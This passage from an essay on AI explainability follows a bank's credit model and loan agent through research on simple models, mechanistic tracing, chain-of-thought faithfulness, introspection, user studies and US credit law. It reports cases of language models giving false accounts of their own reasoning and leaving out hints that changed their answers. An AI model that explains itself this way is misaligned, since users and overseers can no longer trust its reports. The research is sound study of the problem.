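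But a false story can be coherent, especially to someone who has seen only one decision. Suppose the bank gives our applicant the false explanation from earlier, that she hasn't lived at her address long enough. Nothing she knows contradicts it, so she stays where she is and applies again when her value for years is 0.9, with the same income and debt. Her score is now 0.15, lower than before. The bank refuses her, and she may well conclude that she needs to wait a little longer.

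Jacovi and his co-authors answer that people should be able to question the system and revise their picture of it when that picture turns out to be wrong. If our applicant could ask for her score with years at her address set to 1.0, she would see it fall to 0.1, which would contradict the bank's story. Jacovi and his co-authors leave it to society or regulators to decide how much checking is enough, but in practice the bank decides what the applicant can ask. And if coherence is a good test only when somebody has looked hard for contradictions, then it is valuable mainly as a way to check whether an explanation is faithful, because thorough checking tends to expose false stories, and it is a poor substitute for faithfulness itself.

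### Using a simpler model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people should stop explaining complicated models for important decisions and use simple ones instead. In 2019, she argued that an explanation of a complicated model has to be wrong somewhere, because one that agreed with the model in every case would make the model unnecessary. She also finds that simple models are often as accurate as complicated ones, or nearly so, when the data consists of meaningful columns, as in credit files. This contradicts the common belief that simple models are much less accurate.

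A simple model also lets people notice when it has learned a misleading pattern. Rich Caruana and colleagues built a readable model to predict the risk of dying from pneumonia, and found that having asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthma patients probably survived more often because doctors treated them quickly and aggressively. A hospital that relied on the model could have sent asthma patients home. Because the model had a separate term for asthma, a doctor could find that term and set it to zero.

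Rudin's argument is weaker for photographs and text, where single pixels or words mean little and simple models perform much worse than neural networks. The loan agent couldn't use a short formula to interpret an applicant's letter. A bottleneck model partly solves this problem because the step from concepts to decision can be simple even if the step from pixels to concepts is not.

Her argument seems strong to me for credit decisions, but a model can be simple without using familiar concepts, as our credit network shows. A model that only adds up a separate term for each input couldn't contain h2. A model that also allows terms for pairs of inputs could, and the bank could plot the term for debt and years on a chart. A reviewer would see exactly what that term did, but would still have to find a way to describe it to the applicant.

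The bank could also drop h2 and use 2·income − debt as the whole score, with the same minimum of 0.5. It would still refuse our applicant, but "your debt is too high for your income" would be a complete and faithful explanation. The long-term resident would get his loan. Whether this change would lose the bank money depends on whether people with debts and long residence really default more often, which the bank could check in its own records.

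## Can a language model explain itself in everyday words?

Unlike the credit network, a language model can reply when someone asks why it gave an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) checked one such explanation against the computation that produced the answer. They asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school.

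Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 using two calculations that ran side by side, neither of which carried a 1. One estimated the size of the answer, using a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" that activated another for "the sum is near 92". The other used only the last digits, because the model had memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give the right answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

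According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learned to add by having its weights adjusted until it got sums right, but learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. In Miller's terms, the model's reply is a good justification, since carrying the 1 does show that the sum is 95. But it is a false account of how the model reached that answer, much like the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing their stockings.

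### How the researchers traced the sum

The tracing method has four steps:

1. The researchers train a substitute for part of the model, which reproduces its activity using 30 million features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. They add correction terms for whatever the substitute gets wrong.
2. For one particular prompt, they calculate how strongly each feature raises or lowers later features and the answer. They discard the features with little effect, which leaves a diagram called an attribution graph.
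3. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. For addition, they plotted when each feature was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.
4. They change some features in the *original* model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters most because the graph describes the substitute. For example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model read a citation of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960 and predicted 1995 as the volume's year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the feature to work out last digits even when the text contains no sum.

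Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from this method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those, they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. So the evidence that the two calculations exist is stronger than the evidence that the model never carries a 1. A carrying step could be hidden in the correction terms, which nobody can interpret, although the model wouldn't need one to get this sum right.

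A self-explanation can also agree with the tracing. In another test, researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, and explained that her condition strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active before the model wrote the word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. The explanation therefore included something the model had used, but it left out that the pregnancy had counted for much more than most of the symptoms.

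### Planting a hint in the question

An easier way to test self-explanations is to give the model a cue that can change its answer, then check whether its explanation acknowledges the cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B". They kept only the cases where the model switched to B when the cue was added. Another language model then judged whether the response acknowledged the cue's influence, which required more than repeating the sentence about the professor.

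The responses they judged were chains of thought, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. One question was which culture people used to call the temple-mound builders. Without the cue, a model correctly chose the Mississippian. With the cue, one response said that the Mississippian seemed to fit best but that the model should respect the professor's choice, the Hohokam. Another simply claimed that the Hohokam had been the temple-mound builders. A reader who hadn't seen the cue would probably find the second response more convincing, although it is false and leaves out why the answer changed.

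Chua and Evans focused on reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in a long chain of thought. The table shows how often models acknowledged each cue after switching their answers.

| Cue | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model of the older type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
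| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

The reasoning models did much better, but they still left out most of the cues most of the time. Chua and Evans suggest that training may have made the older models worse. Developers often use a second model to predict how much people would like each whole response, and its score doesn't account for whether a cue changed the answer. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, it strongly favoured the ones that left out the cue. This evidence is indirect, since they couldn't use the developers' own scoring models. But it would make sense for this kind of training to favour plausible explanations over faithful ones.

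Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar experiment with six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), including DeepSeek-R1. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, such as a leaked answer key (79.4%), and least often acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%).

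These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, whereas Young found 74.8%, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. Young also compared two ways of judging the same responses. When the hint was the professor's opinion, a method that began by searching for phrases like "the professor said" gave a rate of 97.3%, while a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave 53.9%. Evidently, models often mention the professor's opinion without indicating that they relied on it.

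The gap between the chain of thought and the final answer was even larger. Using a rough keyword search, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but final answers are usually brief and leave out a lot. The reason makes no difference to an applicant who sees only the final answer.

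The loan agent gets most of its information from files and tools, which may make its chain of thought a less reliable explanation of its decisions. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, asked 15 open-weight models about issues such as whether a county should resettle refugees. They put signs of the user's leanings either in the user's message or in something a tool returned, such as a batch of emails. When an answer followed those leanings, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the leanings from raw material. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them record it more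 often.

Some of these answers may have matched the user's leanings by coincidence, in which case there was no decision to record. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model took a firm position without the cue, but they couldn't eliminate it. Still, their results suggest that if the loan agent found an email in which a branch manager complained about people from one part of town, its chain of thought would be less likely to mention the email than to mention an instruction in the bank's own request.

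*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues against treating these rates as a measure of faithfulness, because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection has some merit. A professor's opinion might make a model look harder for arguments in favour of B, and those arguments might then really lead it to B. Its chain of thought would be incomplete but not false. That might satisfy a researcher studying how the model reasons, but an applicant would want to know about the branch manager's email.

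### Reasoning before the answer and explaining afterwards

Language models produce text one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before giving a sum, it can use what it has written, as people use notes on paper. In the addition study, Claude gave the answer first and the explanation second, so the explanation can't have contributed to the answer.

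A model that writes out its reasoning before answering doesn't necessarily use it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing steps from their reasoning to see whether the answer changed. On mathematics problems, the steps were necessary 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 54% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus got 86 to 96% of the answers right across all six tasks, but its steps were necessary at most 15% of the time on each task, and the study calls such reasoning "decorative".

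If a problem is easy enough for a model to solve without notes, removing a step from its written reasoning won't change the answer, even if the step accurately describes how the model solved it. People also write out working for sums they can do in their heads. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the written steps are inaccurate, but it does mean nobody can assume the model followed them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides more direct evidence of rationalisation. It found that a model's answer could sometimes be read from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. When that activity was pushed towards another answer, the model made up reasoning to support that one.

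An explanation written afterwards may be more than a guess. When a language model writes a new word, it can draw on both the text and its internal activity from earlier words. So if a bank asks its agent why it refused someone, the agent could in principle use some of the activity that led to the refusal. Whether it does is a question about introspection.

### Can models report their own states?

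Researchers test introspection by putting something into a model's activity and asking the model whether it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method called concept injection. The experimenters find the direction in the model's activity that corresponds to a concept, add it while the model processes unrelated text, and ask the model about its internal state. Since they chose the concept, they know the correct answer. They found that models can report such states accurately in some circumstances, but warn that nothing like this injection happens in ordinary use.

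*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

- *Accuracy*: it describes the internal state correctly.
- *Grounding*: it would change if the state changed.
- *Internality*: the state influences it from inside the model. If a model notices that it keeps writing about lightning and concludes that lightning must be on its mind, that doesn't count.
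- *Metacognitive representation*: it comes from a representation of the state itself, and isn't just the state turned directly into words.

Claude's story about carrying the 1 fails the first condition, assuming the tracing was right. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the experimenters ensured internality by injecting the concept during one turn of a conversation and removing the injection before the next. The visible text was the same with or without the injection, but the answers still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. On the researchers' account, the concept persists and the model reads it when it answers. They don't claim that the model has a dedicated ability to monitor itself.

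This is real access to what is active, but an applicant wants to know why the model did something. A model could correctly report that "missed payments" was active when it refused her, even if the refusal depended entirely on her postcode.

Other methods bypass the model's own report and turn its activity into sentences. Researchers can insert the activity into a prompt for the model to describe, or train a second model to answer questions about it. They can also train a pair of models, one to describe the activity in words and the other to reconstruct it from the description. The resulting descriptions can express whole phrases and relationships, but they can also include content that isn't in the activity, so a bank that used one of these methods would have to check its explanations too.

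### The part of a model's activity that it can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues tried to separate the activity that a model can report from the rest. The title refers to a theory in neuroscience, according to which the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate thought. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other Anthropic models with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At each layer of the model, it uses two calculations:

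- J = the average, over 1,000 texts, of how the activity in the last layer responds to a tiny change in the activity at this layer
- word scores = W·norm(J·h), where h is the activity now, "norm" rescales it, and W is the model's own conversion from last-layer activity to a score for each word

The lens gives the highest scores to the words that the model's current activity would tend to make it say, now or later, in an average context. For example, when the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", although that word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Each word has its own direction in the activity. The J-space is the set of combinations of a small number of these directions, usually up to 25.

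They then tested whether the J-space affects what the model does. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Similar swaps on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step produced the expected answer 70% of the time. In another test, they told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's full representation of each item into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part, even though the inside part made up only about 6 or 7% of the representation.

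The most important results here concern what happens outside the J-space. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. So the activity behind its answer about the language did not determine the language it wrote in.

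Similarly, when the model continued text with lines of a fixed length, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there made no difference. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the model correctly answered 46. When they swapped the forties for the sixties, it answered 65. The number it reported came from activity that played no part in breaking the lines, so a correct answer about a line's length is not evidence about why the model started a new one.

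The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but its influence could be larger than that, because small signals can have large effects. To find out which tasks depend on it, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed its ten most active directions. Performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing, and translation and summarising got much worse. But the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions, and find facts in a passage about as well as before. The model also depended less on the J-space when it wrote out the steps of a mathematics problem, which supports the idea that a chain of thought can do part of the computation.

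If a bank's model sorts applicants' letters into reliable and unreliable the way it sorts texts into positive and negative, most of the activity behind its decision may be outside the J-space. The model could still produce an explanation, but it would have little access to that activity. This is an extrapolation, since Gurnee and colleagues didn't test credit decisions, and they say they can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space.

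The boundary may also partly reflect the method. The lens detects only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. It shows "prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, as two separate words. It doesn't show how concepts relate, so "debt" and "address" could appear together without any sign that the combination matters. A concept like h2 might not appear at all. Most of the evidence comes from a company studying its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

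### When a self-explanation is evidence

A model's explanation of its own decision may be plausible, but it is evidence of how the model decided only if the model would have been less likely to give it after deciding another way. Claude would presumably have described carrying the 1 whichever method it had used, so its description is almost no evidence of which one it used.

The same reasoning applies to what a model leaves out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the branch manager's email changed the agent's decision, and that the agent never mentions the email if it had no effect. If the agent mentions such an influence at a rate r, its silence reduces the chance to (1 − r)/(2 − r). At the 59% rate that Chua and Evans found for DeepSeek-R1 when the influence was the professor's opinion, this is 29%. At the 7% they found for the corresponding model of the older type, it is 48%, so silence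 would be almost no evidence that the email had no effect. Nobody knows the right rate for a manager's email, and in the experiments the rate varied greatly with the type of influence.

The bank can do better by testing the explanation. Suppose the agent says it refused an applicant because she missed two payments. The bank runs the agent 100 times on each of several versions of her file, with these invented results:

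| Version of the file | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original | 92 |
| Without the missed payments | 90 |
| With a different postcode | 15 |
| With both changes | 12 |

The missed payments hardly affect the decisions, so the explanation is plausible but not faithful. If removing them had reduced the refusals to 15, the bank would have had good reason to believe the explanation. The bank also needs to test changes in combination, because two factors might each be enough for a refusal, and removing only one would then have no effect. Most of the evidence comes from the test, and the self-explanation mainly helps the bank decide what to test.

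Even an explanation that passes the test can leave out something important. Suppose a chatbot made decisions the same way as the credit network, and told the long-term resident that it had refused him because of his debt. If the bank lowered the debt in his file from 0.6 to 0.2, he would get the loan, so the explanation would pass. But it would leave out his long residence, even though he would also have got the loan with the same debt and a shorter residence. The chatbot might have no word for this combination of debt and long residence.

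## What do laypeople understand from the explanations they are given?

When a chatbot tells the long-term resident that it refused him because of his debt, he will probably add to that explanation. He may assume that the system considered his steady job and decided it wasn't enough, as a loan officer might have, although his job isn't one of its inputs. Researchers have run experiments on both what people add to explanations and what they learn from them.

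### Seeing a mind in the machine

De Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, analysed how people explained robots' behaviour in their own words. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, take this and similar work as evidence that people explain robots with the same concepts they use for one another, including beliefs and desires. They also cite an earlier questionnaire in which people judged how plausible seven types of explanation were for the behaviour of a person and of a humanoid robot. Participants' judgments were similar for both, but they agreed with each other less about the robot.

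Someone who says a robot "wanted" the ball may not believe that it wants anything. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that few experiments set out to ask people whether they believe robots have minds, and that de Graaf and Malle's did not. On Dennett's view, people would make the same predictions whether or not they believed this. So experiments like theirs show how people habitually explain what robots do, but not what they would say about robot minds on reflection.

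Attributing beliefs to robots can lead people to expect too much of them. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a man or woman distracted a robot and moved a ball from under one cup to another. About 19% of the viewers explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the human was deceiving it, although robots like this arguably have no beliefs about other minds. These viewers were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation.

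Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Upol Ehsan and colleagues (2021) as evidence that AI students and laypeople both read human-like thinking into explanations. Participants imagined that they were space explorers trapped on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All three robots made the same moves, chosen by the same program. One gave reasons for its moves in conversational English, such as needing to wait patiently for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed the unlabeled numbers that the program used to compare possible moves.

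The participants were 96 students on a university AI course and 53 crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) with no knowledge of programming or AI. They ranked the robots on five qualities, including how intelligent and understandable the robots seemed. Overall, the odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times as high for the robot that gave reasons as for the one that announced its moves. The students preferred the robot that gave reasons on all five qualities, but the crowd workers reliably preferred it only for friendliness. Many crowd workers found the plain announcements reassuring because the robot did what it had announced.

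Both groups read too much into the numbers, which gave the program's estimate of the reward from each move but not the reasons for it. The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one with the announcements, yet rated it as more intelligent. Some thought they could use the numbers to debug it. One crowd worker called it intelligent *because* its output was incomprehensible.

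Since the robots made the same moves, any difference in people's confidence came from the presentation. The difference between the groups is harder to attribute to AI training, because students and crowd workers differ in many other ways. Participants also had to rank the robots without ties, so the results don't show how much they trusted any robot.

People's trust in a chatbot's advice varies with the mental states they attribute to it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people to rate a language model's mental capacities, then let them revise their answers to a task after seeing its advice. People who thought it more intelligent took its advice more often, but those who thought it more capable of experiences such as emotions tended to take it less often. These are correlations, but they suggest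 that attributing feelings to a chatbot is separate from trusting its judgment.

Even a familiar reason can sound implausible when a machine gives it. Earlier experiments found that people suspect bad intentions or hidden risks when a human or a robot makes an overly generous offer without a sufficient explanation. In these experiments, the human or robot offered a cookie along with $2, and justified the offer by claiming to have eaten cookies with friends. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch repeated the experiment and asked participants how plausible this explanation was. Participants found it implausible from a robot, but not from a human. Bank software that writes "I was worried about your debts" could have the same problem.

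### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

An explanation might satisfy people, make them trust the system, help them predict what it will do, or help them act. Suppose the bank tells our applicant, "Your debt is high for your income."

| Outcome | Question | Result for our applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Does she like the explanation? | Probably, since it is short and familiar |
| Trust | Will she rely on the system more? | Perhaps, whether or not she should |
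| Accurate prediction | Can she tell who else will get a loan? | Not always: the newcomer and the long-term resident have the same debt and income, but only the newcomer gets one |
| Ability to act | Can she get a better result? | Yes, if she cuts her debt to 0.40 and nothing else changes |

So the same sentence can be useful advice but a poor guide to the system. Asking people only whether they liked it won't show how useful it is or how well it describes the system. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) studied a program that detects toxic comments and measured separately how well people thought they understood it, how well they actually did, and how much they trusted it. It also compared people by age, gender, experience and personality, and concluded that laypeople may be more alike than different. If that is right, writing a separate explanation for each type of customer is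 unlikely to solve a bank's problem.

### Understanding that shrinks when someone tests it

People often think they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until somebody asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether feature attributions produce the same illusion. They asked people without technical training to imagine being private lenders on a website. Each participant saw 16 loan requests in a table, with a prediction of whether the borrower would fall behind on payments. The colour of each cell showed the Shapley value of the fact in it.

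Forty people took part with a researcher present, and 107 crowd workers took part online. They rated how well they understood the system, took a test of that understanding, and then rated it again. Their ratings fell after the test, and Chromik and colleagues conclude that the attributions had given them an illusion of understanding. The drop alone doesn't show how wrong people were, since a hard test could lead even a well-informed person to give a lower rating. The model was also a collection of 100 decision trees rather than a neural network, but people see the same kind of table for both.

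Chromik and colleagues suggest two ways the illusion could arise. People may generalize from a few cases to a rule that doesn't fit the others. They may also mistake knowing the names of a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together. The second possibility suggests that better words may not solve the problem, because people can feel they understand something once it has a name, even if they know little about it. If the bank called h2 "settled-debt risk", our applicant might stop asking what it did.

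In an online study of 200 people, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) distinguished between what people understood from an explanation and what they wrongly inferred from it. It compared lists of important features, pictures of the boundary between decisions, counterfactual explanations and descriptions of the model's structure. People understood the feature lists and pictures best, but they were also especially likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them and tended to be overconfident about these mistakes.

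A similar risk appears in *EUCA* (2021), where participants said that feature attributions showed them "why" and gave them a look behind the scenes. *EUCA* warns that users may fall for a causal illusion and expect changing an important feature to change the real-world outcome. For example, a model might use the age of someone's bank account to predict repayment, but keeping an old account open won't make its owner more likely to repay.

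### How many concepts can people use?

Explanations made of named concepts ought to be easier to follow than tables of numbers. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), with 125 crowd workers and a network that recognises scenes. One example explains the prediction "bedroom" with 37 weighted concepts: +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table, +1.3 for sky, and so on down to −0.1 for a flower. To use such an explanation, people have to identify which concepts are in the picture and combine their weights.

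Participants recognised on average 71.7% of the concepts in each image when there were 8 concepts, and 56.8% when there were 32. Most wanted no more than 32, but existing methods use hundreds or thousands. The bird identification model described earlier would far exceed that limit if it showed all 112 of its concepts.

Even a short list of concepts did little to help people predict the network's output. Participants who saw 8 concepts predicted it correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw example images instead. The results varied a lot between people (by about 24 and 30 percentage points respectively), so this is weak evidence that concepts helped more than example images.

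People may still prefer such explanations. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2023), in *"Help Me Help the AI"*, studied 20 users of Merlin, a bird identification app. Of the types of explanation they were shown, the users preferred those that pointed to parts of the bird, because this resembled how people identify birds. But they were more interested in practical information than technical details. They wanted to know when to trust the app, how to take photographs it could use, and how to get better at recognising birds themselves.

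This study measured what users wanted but didn't test whether they would have achieved it. Birdwatchers can also check an answer in a field guide and try again without consequences, whereas a loan applicant usually can't. Still, advice such as "take the photograph from the side" is useful and doesn't require anyone to name what the network detects.

### Predicting, correcting and contesting

Explanations should help people notice when a task is beyond a system's abilities. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested this with a system that answered questions about photographs and explained its answers in ordinary language. The researchers sometimes gave it only grey versions of the photographs, so it couldn't see the colours. They expected the explanations to reveal this limitation, but the explanations generally made people think the system was more competent, whether it was performing well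 or badly. Ordinary words such as "it can't see colour" would have been enough to describe the problem.

*User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024) suggests why laypeople are at a disadvantage. Specialists compared the explanations with what they knew about the subject and criticised them when they didn't match real cases. Non-specialists had only the explanations to help them understand the model, and these mostly weren't enough. A loan applicant is somewhere in between, because she knows little about lending models but knows her own file better than anyone. She could notice that it lists a debt she has paid off.

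*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) describes a large experiment that included a "placebo explanation". A placebo is useful because even an explanation with no information might make people more careful or more confident. In the experiment, feature attributions helped people's decisions only slightly, and in some cases made them worse.

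*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer et al., 2022) found that people made better decisions with an AI prediction and an explanation than on their own, but no better than with the prediction alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments and found that adding explanations didn't reliably change how well people and AI performed together. These are average results, so some explanations may work well, but a bank shouldn't assume that adding one will help.

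Most of this evidence concerns people who use a system's advice, such as loan officers, rather than the people it makes decisions about. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Riedl, 2019) argues that non-experts mainly want a remedy, meaning a way to correct a perceived failure or get compensation for it. For this they need to know what kind of failure it was, such as a faulty sensor or biased data. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023) reports a study that gave 267 people a loan scenario and varied whether they got an explanation and whether they could contest the decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a right to contest made the process seem fairer. But perceived fairness is closer to satisfaction than to the ability to act, and it doesn't show whether the explanation would have helped anyone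 win an appeal.

### Is missing vocabulary to blame?

In most of these experiments, people struggled with explanations that used words they already knew. The lenders read about education and credit history, and the crowd workers read about beds and coffee tables. A lack of words can't have been the main problem there. But researchers used these features and concepts because they had names, so the experiments don't show how people would cope with something unnamed like h2.

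Researchers can isolate the effect of too much detail. Ramaswamy and colleagues did so by comparing lists of 8 and 32 concepts that used equally ordinary words. But shorter explanations aren't always better. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than feature lists and not detailed enough, although researchers often praise counterfactuals for being simple and brief. Participants also thought the description of the model's structure wasn't detailed enough, probably because they couldn't understand the details it gave.

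Lack of effort can have similar effects, and crowd workers have little reason to study an explanation carefully. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the system's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and explanation together. So people can make better use of an explanation without changing its vocabulary. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, which is another reason not to judge explanations by satisfaction.

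Poor presentation matters too. According to Chromik, in *Making SHAP Rap*, even machine-learning experts, who presumably know the technical terms, have difficulty interpreting charts of Shapley values, and adding text to visual explanations makes them easier to understand. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Wording that reflected the model's confidence, such as "I'm not sure", was enough to make people better at judging which answers were right.

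People may also fail to predict a network's decisions because the explanations they are given are unfaithful, which is harder to rule out. Even a careful reader with a perfect vocabulary would learn something false from such explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene-recognition network using two different collections of labelled photographs. The main concepts behind "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, but plaything and road with the other. Of 123 units in the network, 60 got very different labels, such as "pool table" from one collection and "horse" from the other.

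*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) avoided this problem in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that multiplied either two or eight facts, such as the number of bathrooms, by fixed weights. Some saw the whole formula and others saw only the model's estimate. The formula was completely faithful to the model and used only familiar words. People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but seeing a formula made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. This is the strongest evidence here that explanations can fail even when they are faithful and we have the words for them.

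To test vocabulary directly, researchers would need a faithful explanation of something that has no name. They could use the credit network, for example, and ask three groups of people to predict its decisions on new files:

- One group is told that debt lowers the score and income raises it.
- Another is also told that debt counts for more when someone has lived at the same address for a long time.
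- The third gets the same information as the second, along with a new word for the combination and time to practise using it.

If the second group did much better than the first, that would show the missing information mattered. Only a further improvement in the third group would show that people needed a word. None of the experiments above makes this comparison. They support the narrower claim that people often fail to use explanations even when the words are familiar.

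### Are everyday reasons good enough?

Some researchers think everyday reasons are the right way to explain machines to laypeople, even if those reasons don't match the computation. Thellman and de Graaf propose that robots explain intentional actions by citing beliefs and desires, since people prefer such explanations and already know how to use them. Riedl points out that people also accept one another's reasons, even though they know these don't accurately describe the brain.

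This is persuasive for many purposes. A person whose robot vacuum cleaner stops at the top of the stairs needs to know only that it "thinks" there is a drop, and the sensor readings wouldn't help much more. The word "thinks" is also easy to replace if someone objects to it. It is harder to find words for what follows "thinks". Thellman and de Graaf acknowledge that robots perceive the world differently from people, so an explanation has to refer to things in terms that people can identify. There is still no ordinary way to finish a sentence about h2 that begins "The system believed you were a..."

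The bank could finish the sentence with something close enough, such as "a person with too much debt". Riedl reports that human-like explanations make non-experts feel more trust and comfort, but asks how incorrect ones affect that trust. *Beware the Rationalization Trap* warns, much as Jacovi and colleagues do, that people may fill the gaps in an explanation with wrong guesses. They may also be slow to correct these guesses. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes research on "knowledge shields", arguments people use to protect an oversimplified understanding from evidence against it.

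How much this matters depends on what the person wants to do. If the long-term resident hears only that his debt is too high, he can reduce it from 0.6 to 0.46, and the network will then give him a score of 0.51 and he will get his loan. The everyday reason is enough for that purpose. But he may prefer to challenge the refusal because he thinks it is unfair for a bank to count a long stay at one address against anyone. He can't make that objection, because the explanation didn't mention how long he had lived there.

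## What do laws require, and can a network's decision be stated in those terms?

The long-term resident can't object to something the bank never told him, so some laws give people a right to an explanation. The bank's letter to him would be quite different in the United States and the European Union. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to name the main factors behind the refusal. In the European Union, a company that makes an automated decision has to explain how it used the person's data.

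### Principal reasons in American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. It also entitles anyone refused credit to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. These statements are meant to make discrimination harder to hide and to show people what to improve or which errors to correct.

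The official commentary on Regulation B from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, includes *Comment for 1002.9*, which says the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored" by the lender. If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must be things the officer reviewed in the applicant's record, and if a scoring system made it, they must be factors the system scored. If a lender uses both and an officer turns down an applicant who passed the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the system scored the same facts.

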